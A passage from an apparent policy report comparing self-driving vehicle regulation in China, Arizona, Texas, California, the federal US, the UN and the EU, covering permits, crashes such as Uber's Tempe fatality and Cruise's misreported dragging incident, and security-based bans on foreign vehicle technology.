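By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause, so other companies could not check their own systems for the same fault, and passengers could not judge whether anyone had fixed it. Baidu's cars had apparently returned to Wuhan's streets by then, some with safety drivers.

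Shanghai's new rules in October addressed the kind of failure that had occurred in Wuhan. If a driverless test vehicle breaks down and cannot continue, the company has to get staff to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer normally watches one vehicle, and never more than three. A company with 300 vehicles therefore needs at least 100 officers watching at any time, which removes part of the saving from having no drivers.

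### Did China tighten for its champions or despite them?

The permit freeze is the best evidence that officials will put safety ahead of the industry, but a wish to calm the public explains it at least as well as a change of mind about how safe the cars were. The freeze interrupted a race with the United States that the government wants to win, and The Star reported that Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% in a day. However, officials had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, when Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs and no safety fault was involved. Both freezes followed public trouble in Wuhan and ended within months.

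The new standard looks more like help for the industry. Companies that expected to pass it were pleased. In China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), Momenta executive Rao Qing welcomed a phase in which "large-scale commercialization is built on safety and clear regulatory benchmarks". Industry insiders told News18a that the rules were a critical prerequisite for selling Level 3 cars on a large scale. The head of Huawei's car-software business had already predicted such sales for 2027, the year the standard takes effect, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Until now the ministry has admitted only a few Level 3 models at a time, through a pilot scheme. With a published standard, every maker knows what it has to prove, so more companies can hope to enter even as the requirements become stricter.

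Exports give the government another reason to set safety standards. The United States restricts Chinese vehicle software, so other foreign markets matter more. Baidu began testing in London in July. China backed the UN regulation on automated driving in June, and MIIT says its own standard covers the core requirements of the UN rules. China Securities Journal (2026), a state-owned newspaper, expects common rules to spare carmakers from adapting their cars for each region, but cautions that liability, insurance and crash investigation will remain national matters.

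The government's silence about Wuhan fits this explanation badly. A government trying to build trust abroad would have good reason to publish what went wrong and how Baidu fixed it, since foreign regulators will want to know. It may have judged that disclosure would embarrass Baidu more than it would reassure anyone. In that case, it was protecting the company's reputation in a way that somewhat reduced safety elsewhere.

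The standard may also drive some weaker producers out of the market. If the tests and paperwork were to cost a carmaker 200 million yuan, for example, that would be 200 yuan per car for a company making a million cars, but 10,000 yuan per car for one making 20,000. A small carmaker can avoid some of the cost by buying a finished system that the supplier has already tested with other carmakers, which would benefit suppliers such as Momenta and Huawei.

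A draft notice from October 2026 would put more pressure on companies that develop cars quickly. It would require at least 30,000 km of reliability testing and at least a year of environmental testing covering two winters and a summer. A large, slow carmaker may do most of this already, while a newcomer would have to develop its cars much more slowly. Winter testing also has a clear safety purpose, because batteries and sensors behave differently in the cold. The rule would favor large, slow carmakers, but that is weak evidence that officials wrote it for them.

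## Self-driving rules in Arizona, Texas and California

American states compete for self-driving companies much as Chinese cities do, but no national ministry has to approve the cars first. Arizona attracted companies by requiring very little of them. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars and only later required companies to apply to the state. California, home to most of the developers, built the most demanding permit system in the country, which is evidence against the idea that governments go easy on the companies they host. The federal government has been removing obstacles to self-driving cars since 2025 and says it is racing China.

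### Federal rules for cars, state rules for driving

NHTSA sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. This division worked when every car had a human driver, because the state could test the driver while NHTSA regulated the car. In a robotaxi, the car's own software does the driving, and no federal standard covers how well it drives. The manufacturer has to certify that the vehicle can stop within a set distance, but not that it can detect a child in the road. NHTSA can treat bad driving as a defect and seek a recall, but only once the vehicles are in use.

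The US Department of Transportation kept this division in its September 2026 strategy, according to a law firm's summary, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). Each state has therefore had to decide whether to examine the software, the company or neither.

### Arizona's invitation

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling Arizona's agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars. Companies needed ordinary registration and insurance but no special permit, and they did not have to report their test results.

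Arizona Governor Doug Ducey openly wanted the self-driving business. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies already held one. Uber argued that its cars did not count as autonomous because a person monitored them. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy. About three months later, Uber got the California permit.

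On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes but does not regulate, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles per hour, the car was then some 350 feet away, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 90 feet. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it discarded its record of her path, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

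The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the main cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It also blamed the Arizona Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight. The state had no process for judging whether a test was safe, and still had none when the NTSB issued its findings 20 months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and have experts review it.

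That is a strong finding about Arizona's oversight, but it does not show that California's rules would have saved Herzberg. Uber held a California testing permit at the time. California required a trained test driver but allowed that driver to be alone in the car, and it did not inspect the software. The state's reporting requirements could not have made the operator watch the road, though they might have revealed that Uber's system was performing poorly.

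Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change his general approach. An order he had signed earlier that month let companies run cars with nobody inside if they declared in writing that the cars met certain conditions. A 2021 law kept the reliance on company statements instead of requiring the expert review the NTSB wanted. In October 2020 Waymo, which kept its head office in California, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, years before it could charge for one in San Francisco.

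### Texas takes control from its cities

In 2017 the Texas legislature barred cities and state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. A car could drive with nobody inside if it was able to obey traffic law, met federal standards, carried a data recorder, and was registered and insured. Because the state issued no permits, it could not stop an operator by withdrawing one. Austin could collect complaints about robotaxis but could not ban them from any street.

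A second law, passed in 2025, requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but authorisation became compulsory only on 28 May 2026, after the department had written its rules. An applicant must declare that its vehicles:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
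- carry a recording device;
- comply with federal law;
- can bring themselves to a reasonably safe state, such as a stop, if the driving system fails;
- have title, registration and insurance.

The company must also give the state a plan with instructions for police and firefighters on how to contact the company and how to move or disable a vehicle. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

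Texas's entry requirements are light. The state does not set a minimum test distance or examine the vehicle's driving, and most of the application is self-certification. The main change is that the department can now stop a company from operating. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that a Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane that March and that another had driven into floodwater in April. These mistakes happened too late to explain the 2025 law, but the department can now act on mistakes like them.

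Texas had a local company to consider in Tesla, which moved its head office to Austin in 2021. Tesla launched a small robotaxi service there in June 2025, the month the governor signed the law, although several Austin legislators had asked it to wait until September. The long transition let Tesla operate for almost a year before it needed authorisation, but Waymo got the same period, and the department needed time to write rules because it had never licensed a robotaxi. Texas did add a safety control after Tesla moved there, though it chose one that developers could easily accept.

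### California's permits

California passed a self-driving car law in 2012 with Google's support, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at the company's headquarters. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was already testing on public roads and wanted legal certainty. The law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the detailed rules. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and ride-hailing companies, later added permits for carrying passengers in self-driving cars.

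| Agency | Permit | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Testing with a driver | Tests on public roads | Trained driver ready to take over, $5 million of insurance or equivalent |
| DMV | Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Remote link to the car, plan for police and firefighters, notice to local authorities |
| DMV | Deployment | Public use outside a test | Evidence that the vehicle is safe in its stated conditions, data recorder |
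| CPUC | Pilot, with or without a driver | Free passenger rides | Matching DMV testing permit |
| CPUC | Deployment, with or without a driver | Paid passenger rides | DMV deployment permit and, for driverless rides, a passenger safety plan |

In California, a company needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to sell driverless rides, but only from the DMV to test with a driver. The DMV started issuing testing permits in 2014 and added permits for driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

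Companies testing in California have had to report collisions within ten days and publish a yearly count of "disengagements", times when the system gave up control or the safety driver took over. No other state produced comparable public data. But the counts are a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on difficult streets will look worse than one that tests in an office park, and a company that wants a low count has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

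The DMV updated its rules in April 2026. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* lists changes to data reporting and emergency response plans, and a way to permit driverless freight. The old rules had excluded heavy trucks. A 2025 draft proposed minimum test distances of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The minimum for cars was over five times the distance Pingshan requires before a car can test with an empty driver's seat. Police previously had nobody to ticket when they pulled over a driverless car, but since July 2026 a separate law has let them send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

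### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars blocked fire engines and buses. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

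Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test with a driver on board.

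Cruise at first insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that it hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show all of it, but that a bad internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing the whole video. Nobody from Cruise described the missing part aloud, although staff at the meeting knew about it. The company's first crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

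Cruise had passed every stage of California's permit system, so the permits did not prevent the crash, but they did let the state suspend Cruise afterward. That October, Cruise was also running driverless cars with the same software in Phoenix, Austin and Houston. Arizona and Texas did not suspend it, and Texas had no permit to suspend. Cruise stopped those services itself two days after California acted, when its reputation was already badly damaged. A company whose reputation had suffered less might have kept operating in both states.

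The episode also showed how much the strictest American regulator relied on a company's account of its own crash. If another agency had not seen the full video, Cruise might have kept its permits for some time. Cruise had a stronger incentive to leave things out because so much depended on those permits. A strict permit system therefore needs independent access to vehicle data more than a lenient one does.

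### Why the host state was strict

California may have been strict because its engineers, investors and head offices were unlikely to leave over a permit. Uber took its self-driving cars out of the state in 2016 rather than get a permit, but it kept its head office in San Francisco and later brought the cars back with one. Companies can also write their software in California and launch it elsewhere, as Waymo did in Phoenix. California therefore missed out on some early services because of the permits, but probably lost few engineering jobs. Arizona had fewer engineers and competed by offering companies the use of its roads.

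Tesla's move to Texas is weak evidence that self-driving permit requirements drive companies out of California. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Texas, but Elon Musk announced the head office move in 2021, four years before the service began, after quarrelling with California over pandemic restrictions and complaining about the cost of housing.

Bargaining power explains how California could impose strict rules, but not why it wanted them. Michigan's carmakers are at least as firmly rooted in their state, yet in 2016 Michigan passed a permissive law without comparable permits. An early version let only vehicle manufacturers run driverless ride services, but legislators added a route for technology companies after some of those companies objected. Michigan used its position to help its own industry, while California mostly did not, and the agencies that wrote California's permit rules were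 not trying to build industrial champions.

San Francisco's politics cannot explain the system either, because the state repeatedly overruled the city. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traces the city's latest complaints to traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. The city would not need to take these complaints to Washington if it had real control over the permits. Trade unions may have had more influence, at least over trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy automated trucks, but the DMV still kept such trucks off the road until 2026. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, then sued the department, alleging that it had not properly analysed the economic and human harm of allowing the trucks.

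Regulatory tradition best explains the form of California's permit system. The state has set its own vehicle emission standards since the 1960s, and the CPUC was licensing passenger carriers long before self-driving cars existed. Each permitting agency added self-driving cars to the work it already did, so a company needs two sets of permits. Tradition probably also made officials and companies see a permit as normal. It is impossible to tell from one state how much tradition added to the system's strictness.

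In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues used a National Conference of State Legislatures database to record whether each state had passed self-driving laws between 2010 and 2023 on six topics: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. California was the only state to cover all six. Florida, Michigan and Nevada covered five, and ten states covered none. The paper also describes northeastern states as cautious and southern ones as permissive.

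The counts measure how much a state has legislated, not how strict it is. Texas and Arizona score three each, the same as Massachusetts. They also miss much of what mattered here, because Ducey acted by executive order and California's agencies wrote most of the permit rules. Mallinson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies can get favourable terms from states that compete for them, and that legislators like to cite what neighbouring states are doing. They do not test whether either happened with self-driving cars. The regional pattern is equally consistent with competition between states and with differences in political culture.

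Some governments don't feel that they have to hurry. Washington, DC, which does not allow cars to operate without a driver, held a hearing in July 2026 on a bill to create a permit system. The bill would cap the number of vehicles and tax each mile they drive, with the money going to displaced drivers and public transport. Charles Allen, the council member who wrote the bill, told the hearing that there was an advantage in being a "second mover" who learns from other cities, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The companies disliked the cap and the tax but broadly supported the bill. The District has no major self-driving company of its own to protect or keep, but its customers seem to give it some bargaining power too.

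### The federal race with China

In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a federal framework for automated vehicles that promised to put safety first, remove unnecessary barriers and get more vehicles into commercial use. He said that America was in an "innovation race with China". Loyola (2025) quotes this remark with approval in *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants lighter rules.

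One of the framework's first steps removed a disadvantage for American factories by opening an exemption programme for imported automated vehicles to those built in the United States. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA used the programme to exempt 347 imported vehicles from parts of the federal standards, for projects in 31 states. In August 2025 Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, became the first American maker to receive an exemption under the programme, which it used to give free rides.

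In July 2026 NHTSA went further and let Zoox run a commercial service with up to 2,500 new vehicles a year for two years. This was the first such exemption for a robotaxi. NHTSA judged the vehicle to be as safe as one that met the waived standards. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it has to file extra reports on crashes and on stops in the wrong place, according to Carrier Management (2026). Zoox had a fleet of 105 at the time, so it was unlikely to reach the limit soon.

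Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) warned that Zoox would have an incumbent's advantages and could capture the regulator, since NHTSA had promised oversight that would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". That promise concerns the conditions on Zoox's own exemption, so it is weak evidence that other companies will have to meet rules built around Zoox. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) said Tesla would also benefit. NHTSA acknowledged in its decision that its authority over automated driving was limited, which should make Tesla more confident of releasing its two-seat Cybercab without a lengthy approval.

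NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer companies will need exemptions. The standards require a foot-operated brake, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. It made similar proposals in March for gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says federal rules don't require a steering wheel. In an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he explained that the standards only refer to the wheel indirectly. Loyola writes that the rules do require one, and people often describe the rewrite as dropping that requirement.

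Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the brake proposal would keep the same stopping distances for robotaxis and still require the parking brake to hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes. A brake pedal that nobody is meant to use adds little safety, and a passenger might step on it. The proposal helps the industry without obviously making the standard less strict.

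Two other decisions look more like loosening. On the same day as the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew a plan from the last days of the Biden administration for a voluntary national programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have reported and published data and had independent assessors examine their safety, in return for easier exemptions. Carmakers said the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits, and NHTSA concluded that hardly any companies would take part. That was probably true, but the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety group, had suggested making the programme compulsory, which would have required them to take part.

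NHTSA also trimmed its crash reporting order in 2025 to remove what it called duplication. In *Rules of the Road*, Spitler criticises the new arrangements for letting companies withhold which software a car was using, whether it was driving in conditions it was designed for, and even a basic description of the crash. After the Cruise case, outsiders would most want to read that description.

NHTSA is also working on the first federal requirements for how automated vehicles drive, which Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. They would define the skills a vehicle must have and objective tests for each, so that a maker could certify a vehicle's driving as it now certifies its brakes. The reasons include failures by Waymo's cars, which had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Waymo had recalled thousands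 of vehicles and suspended motorway trips because of the construction zone failures. In July 2026 NHTSA also told developers to stop their cars getting in the way of emergency crews. An administration that wants the industry to grow has reason to fear a public backlash, so the same industrial aim may be behind both the lighter equipment rules and the new driving standards.

NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium, run by an SAE-affiliated industry body, to gather data for these standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, warned that the consortium's work must not replace binding federal rules. Companies with large fleets will have the most data to offer and, as in Puller's model, will be most eager to share data that makes their own methods look necessary.

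### Congress and preemption

NHTSA says the consortium's work will support a single national standard and end the "patchwork" of state rules. But NHTSA's own standards cannot override California's permit requirements for operating a service, so the industry needs Congress to do that.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta drafted in January 2026, would bar states and cities from prohibiting the deployment of automated passenger vehicles and would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Its effect on California's permit system would depend on the wording, since a permit rule also prohibits a company from operating until it qualifies. House leaders left the bill out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport package introduced in May.

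The package does cover automated trucks. Makers would prepare their own safety case, and a federal agency could override state laws that it found stricter than federal ones. A state could therefore lose its own requirements before the federal government had any standard for how a truck's software should drive. In a July letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quotes, Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws and for higher limits on exempted vehicles. Duffy also wanted mandatory safety management systems and data sharing, which would give NHTSA some of what it lost with AV STEP.

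None of this was law by early December 2026. The Eno Center for Transportation had judged that summer that a passenger vehicle bill was unlikely in the current Congress, because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption. After the November elections, campaigners pressed Democrats to abandon the transport package and start again. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) objected that the likely Democratic leader on the House transport committee wanted to build on it instead.

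## The UN regulation on automated driving and the exclusion of foreign vehicles

A company that has satisfied the authorities in California or Shenzhen has to repeat the approval process to sell its automated vehicles in Japan or France. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted common safety rules for automated driving, which should remove much of this repetition. The United States and China both voted for the rules, but each restricts the other's companies on security grounds, so a Chinese car could meet every UN requirement and still be illegal to sell in America.

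### What a manufacturer has to prove

The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, whose members include most large car-making countries. They cover systems that do all the driving within set limits (Level 3 and above). The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

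An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the driving system's life, which the authorities audit. The manufacturer also needs a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the driving system is safe. For example, the manufacturer might claim that its car will not hit cyclists when turning, argue that the sensors detect them early enough, and support the argument with simulations, track tests and road trials.

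Auditors must also check the test methods, including how reliable the simulations are. If a simulator gives wet roads too much grip, even a million simulated miles on them provide little evidence that the vehicle is safe in the rain. Once the vehicles are in use, the company must monitor them, record safety data and report serious events.

The regulation sets no crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each company explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and does not treat any one method as better than the others.

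How strict the regulation is will depend on which definitions the authorities accept. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react travels about 10 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.5 seconds travels about 21. A company that chooses the slower driver as its model lets its car travel about 10 metres further before it has to brake for a child.

### Recognition abroad and the parallel text

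The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. The first, from 1958, has 62 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. When one country's authority approves a vehicle under a regulation, the other countries that apply that regulation must accept the approval without further checks. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities "receiving" a vehicle approved elsewhere would also have certain powers of approval authorities. Britain replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them.

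Recognition makes it harder for a country to protect its own companies with unusual requirements, but it also tempts governments to help them through lax approvals. Without changing the regulation, a government can let its authority accept a weaker safety case, and every other country then has to admit the vehicle. Volkswagen sold diesel cars across Europe with approvals from authorities that had not looked for the illegal software. The forum is preparing guidance so that authorities judge safety cases consistently. The working party that oversees the drafting group has also asked for the group to continue for another three years, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

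A country cannot hold vehicles approved elsewhere to a higher safety standard than the regulation requires. Britain's government had already cited the draft regulation as a reason not to set a higher benchmark at home.

The second treaty, from 1998, includes the United States, Canada and China, and has no mutual recognition. Countries with self-certification need a separate text because their authorities issue no approvals that others could recognise. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, describes this version as a non-binding template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and must tell the forum in writing if it decides it cannot. The American vote therefore began a process but did not create an American rule. NHTSA had asked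 the public how the text might affect innovation and whether it conflicted with existing federal standards.

China approves vehicles before they go on sale, so self-certification does not explain its position. Staying outside the 1958 treaty lets it decide for itself which foreign vehicles to admit. Its delegate said that the national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the UN text. Yet a Chinese company can apply to a European authority and use that approval in all the countries that recognise it, while a European company still needs China's own approval to sell there.

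### Who wrote the rules and what they gain

Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) credits China in its headline with leading the work, then names China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as joint leaders. France led a review of existing regulations that assume a human driver, which produced about 90 amendments. A Dutch official coordinated the work on guidance. Richard Damm of Germany, who has also headed the country's vehicle approval authority, the KBA, chaired the working party that sent the drafts to the forum.

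The official reports from 2026 mostly record delegates congratulating one another and reveal little about who gave way on what. Earlier papers show some differences. In 2020 France wanted audits combined with physical tests, some standardised and some tailored to each use, according to a position paper hosted by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020). The final text keeps both but gives more weight to audits. In late 2025 Australia proposed changes on remote shutdown, Germany on how a vehicle handles signals from other systems, and carmakers and suppliers on the use of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. One outside group wanted "other road users" to include animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

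Governments gain most obviously from lower costs. If each approval of a safety case costs €4 million and a company sells 2,000 robotaxis across eight countries, eight separate approvals would add €16,000 to the cost of each vehicle, while one approval recognised everywhere would add €2,000. The saving matters most to companies with small fleets, which still include almost all robotaxi companies outside the United States and China. Because foreign rivals save just as much, recognition is a good tool for a government that expects to export but a bad one if it cares only about its home market.

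Governments also gain if their companies already do what the common rule requires. The EU's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already required safety management, checks on simulations and reporting once vehicles were in use. CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, reported in *European Commission to launch first EU type-approval regulation for the safety assessment* that the rules included many of its proposals on how to assess safety. A company that had prepared for EU approval would find much of the UN regulation familiar.

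This is suggestive, but the UN group had been working since 2019, so the EU may have borrowed as much from the group's drafts as the group did from the EU. Safety cases also have a long history in industries such as railways and nuclear power, so an authority could have found the idea useful without a European carmaker inventing it.

Chinese companies may benefit sooner than European ones. *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, lists WeRide in Madrid, Momenta in Munich and Pony.ai in Zagreb, where Uber launched a commercial service with Pony.ai in April. Such an advantage for Chinese companies would be surprising if the EU had helped write the regulation to protect its own carmakers. However, several of these companies have European partners. Pony.ai is working with the carmaker Stellantis in Luxembourg, and WeRide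 has developed a minibus with Renault.

Damm said that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety", and it does add requirements in countries that had no rules for these systems. But leaving out numerical limits made agreement easier, since no country had to accept a figure that its own companies might miss. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the regulations a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

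### How the EU is lifting its own limit

The EU's limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle was meant to be temporary. In its *Commission Implementing Regulation* of 2022, the European Commission promised rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024, but it missed that date. In May 2025 it planned to lift the limit for automated parking that year and for other uses by 2026, according to a parliamentary exchange between Maran and Séjourné (2025).

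Automated parking came first, but not until 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, sets requirements for cars that park themselves after the driver gets out. The cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in or crossing their path. Authorities set the pass-or-fail criteria for a list of test scenarios, such as an object placed just behind a curve on a ramp. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in June, then let manufacturers seek approval for such cars in unlimited numbers. Safety is enough to explain why parking came before robotaxis, because an authority can write much firmer tests for a slow car in a car park than for a robotaxi in Paris.

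The Commission has been open about the industrial aim. Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industrial strategy, wanted the EU to "remain a global leader in the automotive industry", according to *Driverless cars* (Bonini, 2025). But the limit seems to have held back very few vehicles so far. In *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026), the transport commissioner called it the biggest remaining barrier but also said it was far above the number of vehicles companies were deploying.

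The limit can still discourage investment. A company that spends €300 million developing a vehicle and sells 1,500 a year for five years has to recover €40,000 from each one. If it sold 50,000 a year, it would have to recover €1,200 from each.

An approved vehicle still needs permission to drive because traffic law remains national, and few EU countries allow highly automated vehicles on their roads. In June 2026, 17 European countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders. In December, the European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities* still listed differing national procedures as one of the obstacles. The programme it describes aims to expand Level 4 services and strengthen Europe's car industry.

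### The American ban on Chinese and Russian technology

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule on connected vehicles, a category that includes nearly all new cars. The rule covers the parts and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth equipment, and the software for automated driving at Level 3 and above. It applies to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The department left lorries and buses for later.

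| From | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Importing or selling cars with communication or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia |
| Model year 2027 | Sales of connected cars by manufacturers linked to China or Russia, even if they build them in America |
| Model year 2030 | Importing communication hardware linked to China or Russia, including inside finished cars |

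A company is "linked" if it is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of either country. Companies can apply for individual exceptions. The department gave two security reasons: cars collect data about their drivers and surroundings, which a foreign government could obtain, and someone with access to the software could interfere with the cars remotely.

The second danger is more serious for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones. An accidental breakdown stopped more than 100 Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, and a deliberate shutdown of a larger fleet could block roads across a city. But the rule does not cover how well a car normally drives.

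### China's controls on driving and mapping data

China's rules on car data, in force since October 2021, treat some information as "important", including images and traffic data from around military and government sites and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Companies must keep important data in China unless they pass a security assessment before exporting it. The rules apply to both Chinese and foreign companies, but they are a greater burden on a foreign company that wants to train one driving system on data from all its markets.

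China's mapping controls restrict foreign companies more than domestic ones. In 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources confirmed that recording roads with a self-driving car's sensors and positioning equipment can count as surveying, which requires a licence. Foreign-invested companies must leave this work to a licensed Chinese company. Tesla, for instance, has relied on Baidu for maps. A foreign developer may therefore have to pay a direct competitor for mapping that its cars depend on.

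### Telling security from protection

The same rule can often serve both national security and the protection of domestic industry, so ministers' explanations are weak evidence of its purpose. It is more useful to check whether the rule targets a dangerous property or a nationality, whether a milder remedy would work, and who gains sales. The table applies these checks to the American and Chinese rules and to Volkswagen's proposal to require companies to write some of their code in Europe.

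| Rule | What it targets | Possible milder remedy | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vehicle rule | The supplier's ties to China or Russia | Local data storage, inspection of every update | American and other non-Chinese makers and suppliers |
| Chinese data storage | The type of data | Removing sensitive details before export | Chinese data centres |
| Chinese mapping licences | The collector's nationality | Local storage and supervised collection | Licensed Chinese map companies |
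| Volkswagen's proposal | Where programmers work | Inspection of the code | Companies with programmers in Europe |

China's storage rule looks the most like a genuine security measure. Volkswagen's proposal looks the least like one, because a programmer can write a dangerous fault as easily in Munich as in Shanghai.

The American rule is harder to judge because a supplier's nationality may itself be the risk. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese company may be unable to refuse an order that an American company would never receive. Inspection is an imperfect remedy because an update can change the code after it has been inspected. An independent American company could check and release each update, but it might miss a well-hidden flaw. Storing data locally would deal fairly well with the risk of ordinary data transfers, so the case for a ban is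 stronger for software that can control the car than for equipment that only collects information.

The rule also hurts some American companies, which is evidence that it is not purely protectionist. Carmakers that bought Chinese communication equipment have to find new suppliers, and those that build cars in China for American buyers may lose that business. The rule does not apply to hardware until 2030, which reduces their costs. That delay is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, though a carmaker cannot redesign its electronics in a few months.

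A 100% tariff already kept most Chinese electric cars out of the United States when the department issued the rule, so the rule probably did little to raise American manufacturers' sales immediately. But it gives them new protection because it would also stop a Chinese company from selling connected cars built at a factory in Ohio, which the tariff would not. Cars built in the United States would be the best place to try a milder remedy, because American inspectors could visit the factory and its data centre.

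The ban also weakens a common argument for lighter American safety rules. Officials who want to loosen the rules say America is racing China, but Chinese robotaxis cannot easily compete with Waymo in Phoenix if the American government keeps them out. The two countries' companies compete mainly in places such as London and Madrid. Experience at home can help an American company win there, but so can a safety record that foreign authorities trust.

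## What the vehicle cases show and how far they apply to AI models

Nearly every government in the vehicle cases wanted self-driving companies to succeed on its territory. Their rules differ more in how a company has to demonstrate safety than in the level of safety they require. Britain, China and the UN regulation all use some version of a careful, competent driver as the benchmark.

| | Britain | Germany | China | US states |
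|---|---|---|---|---|
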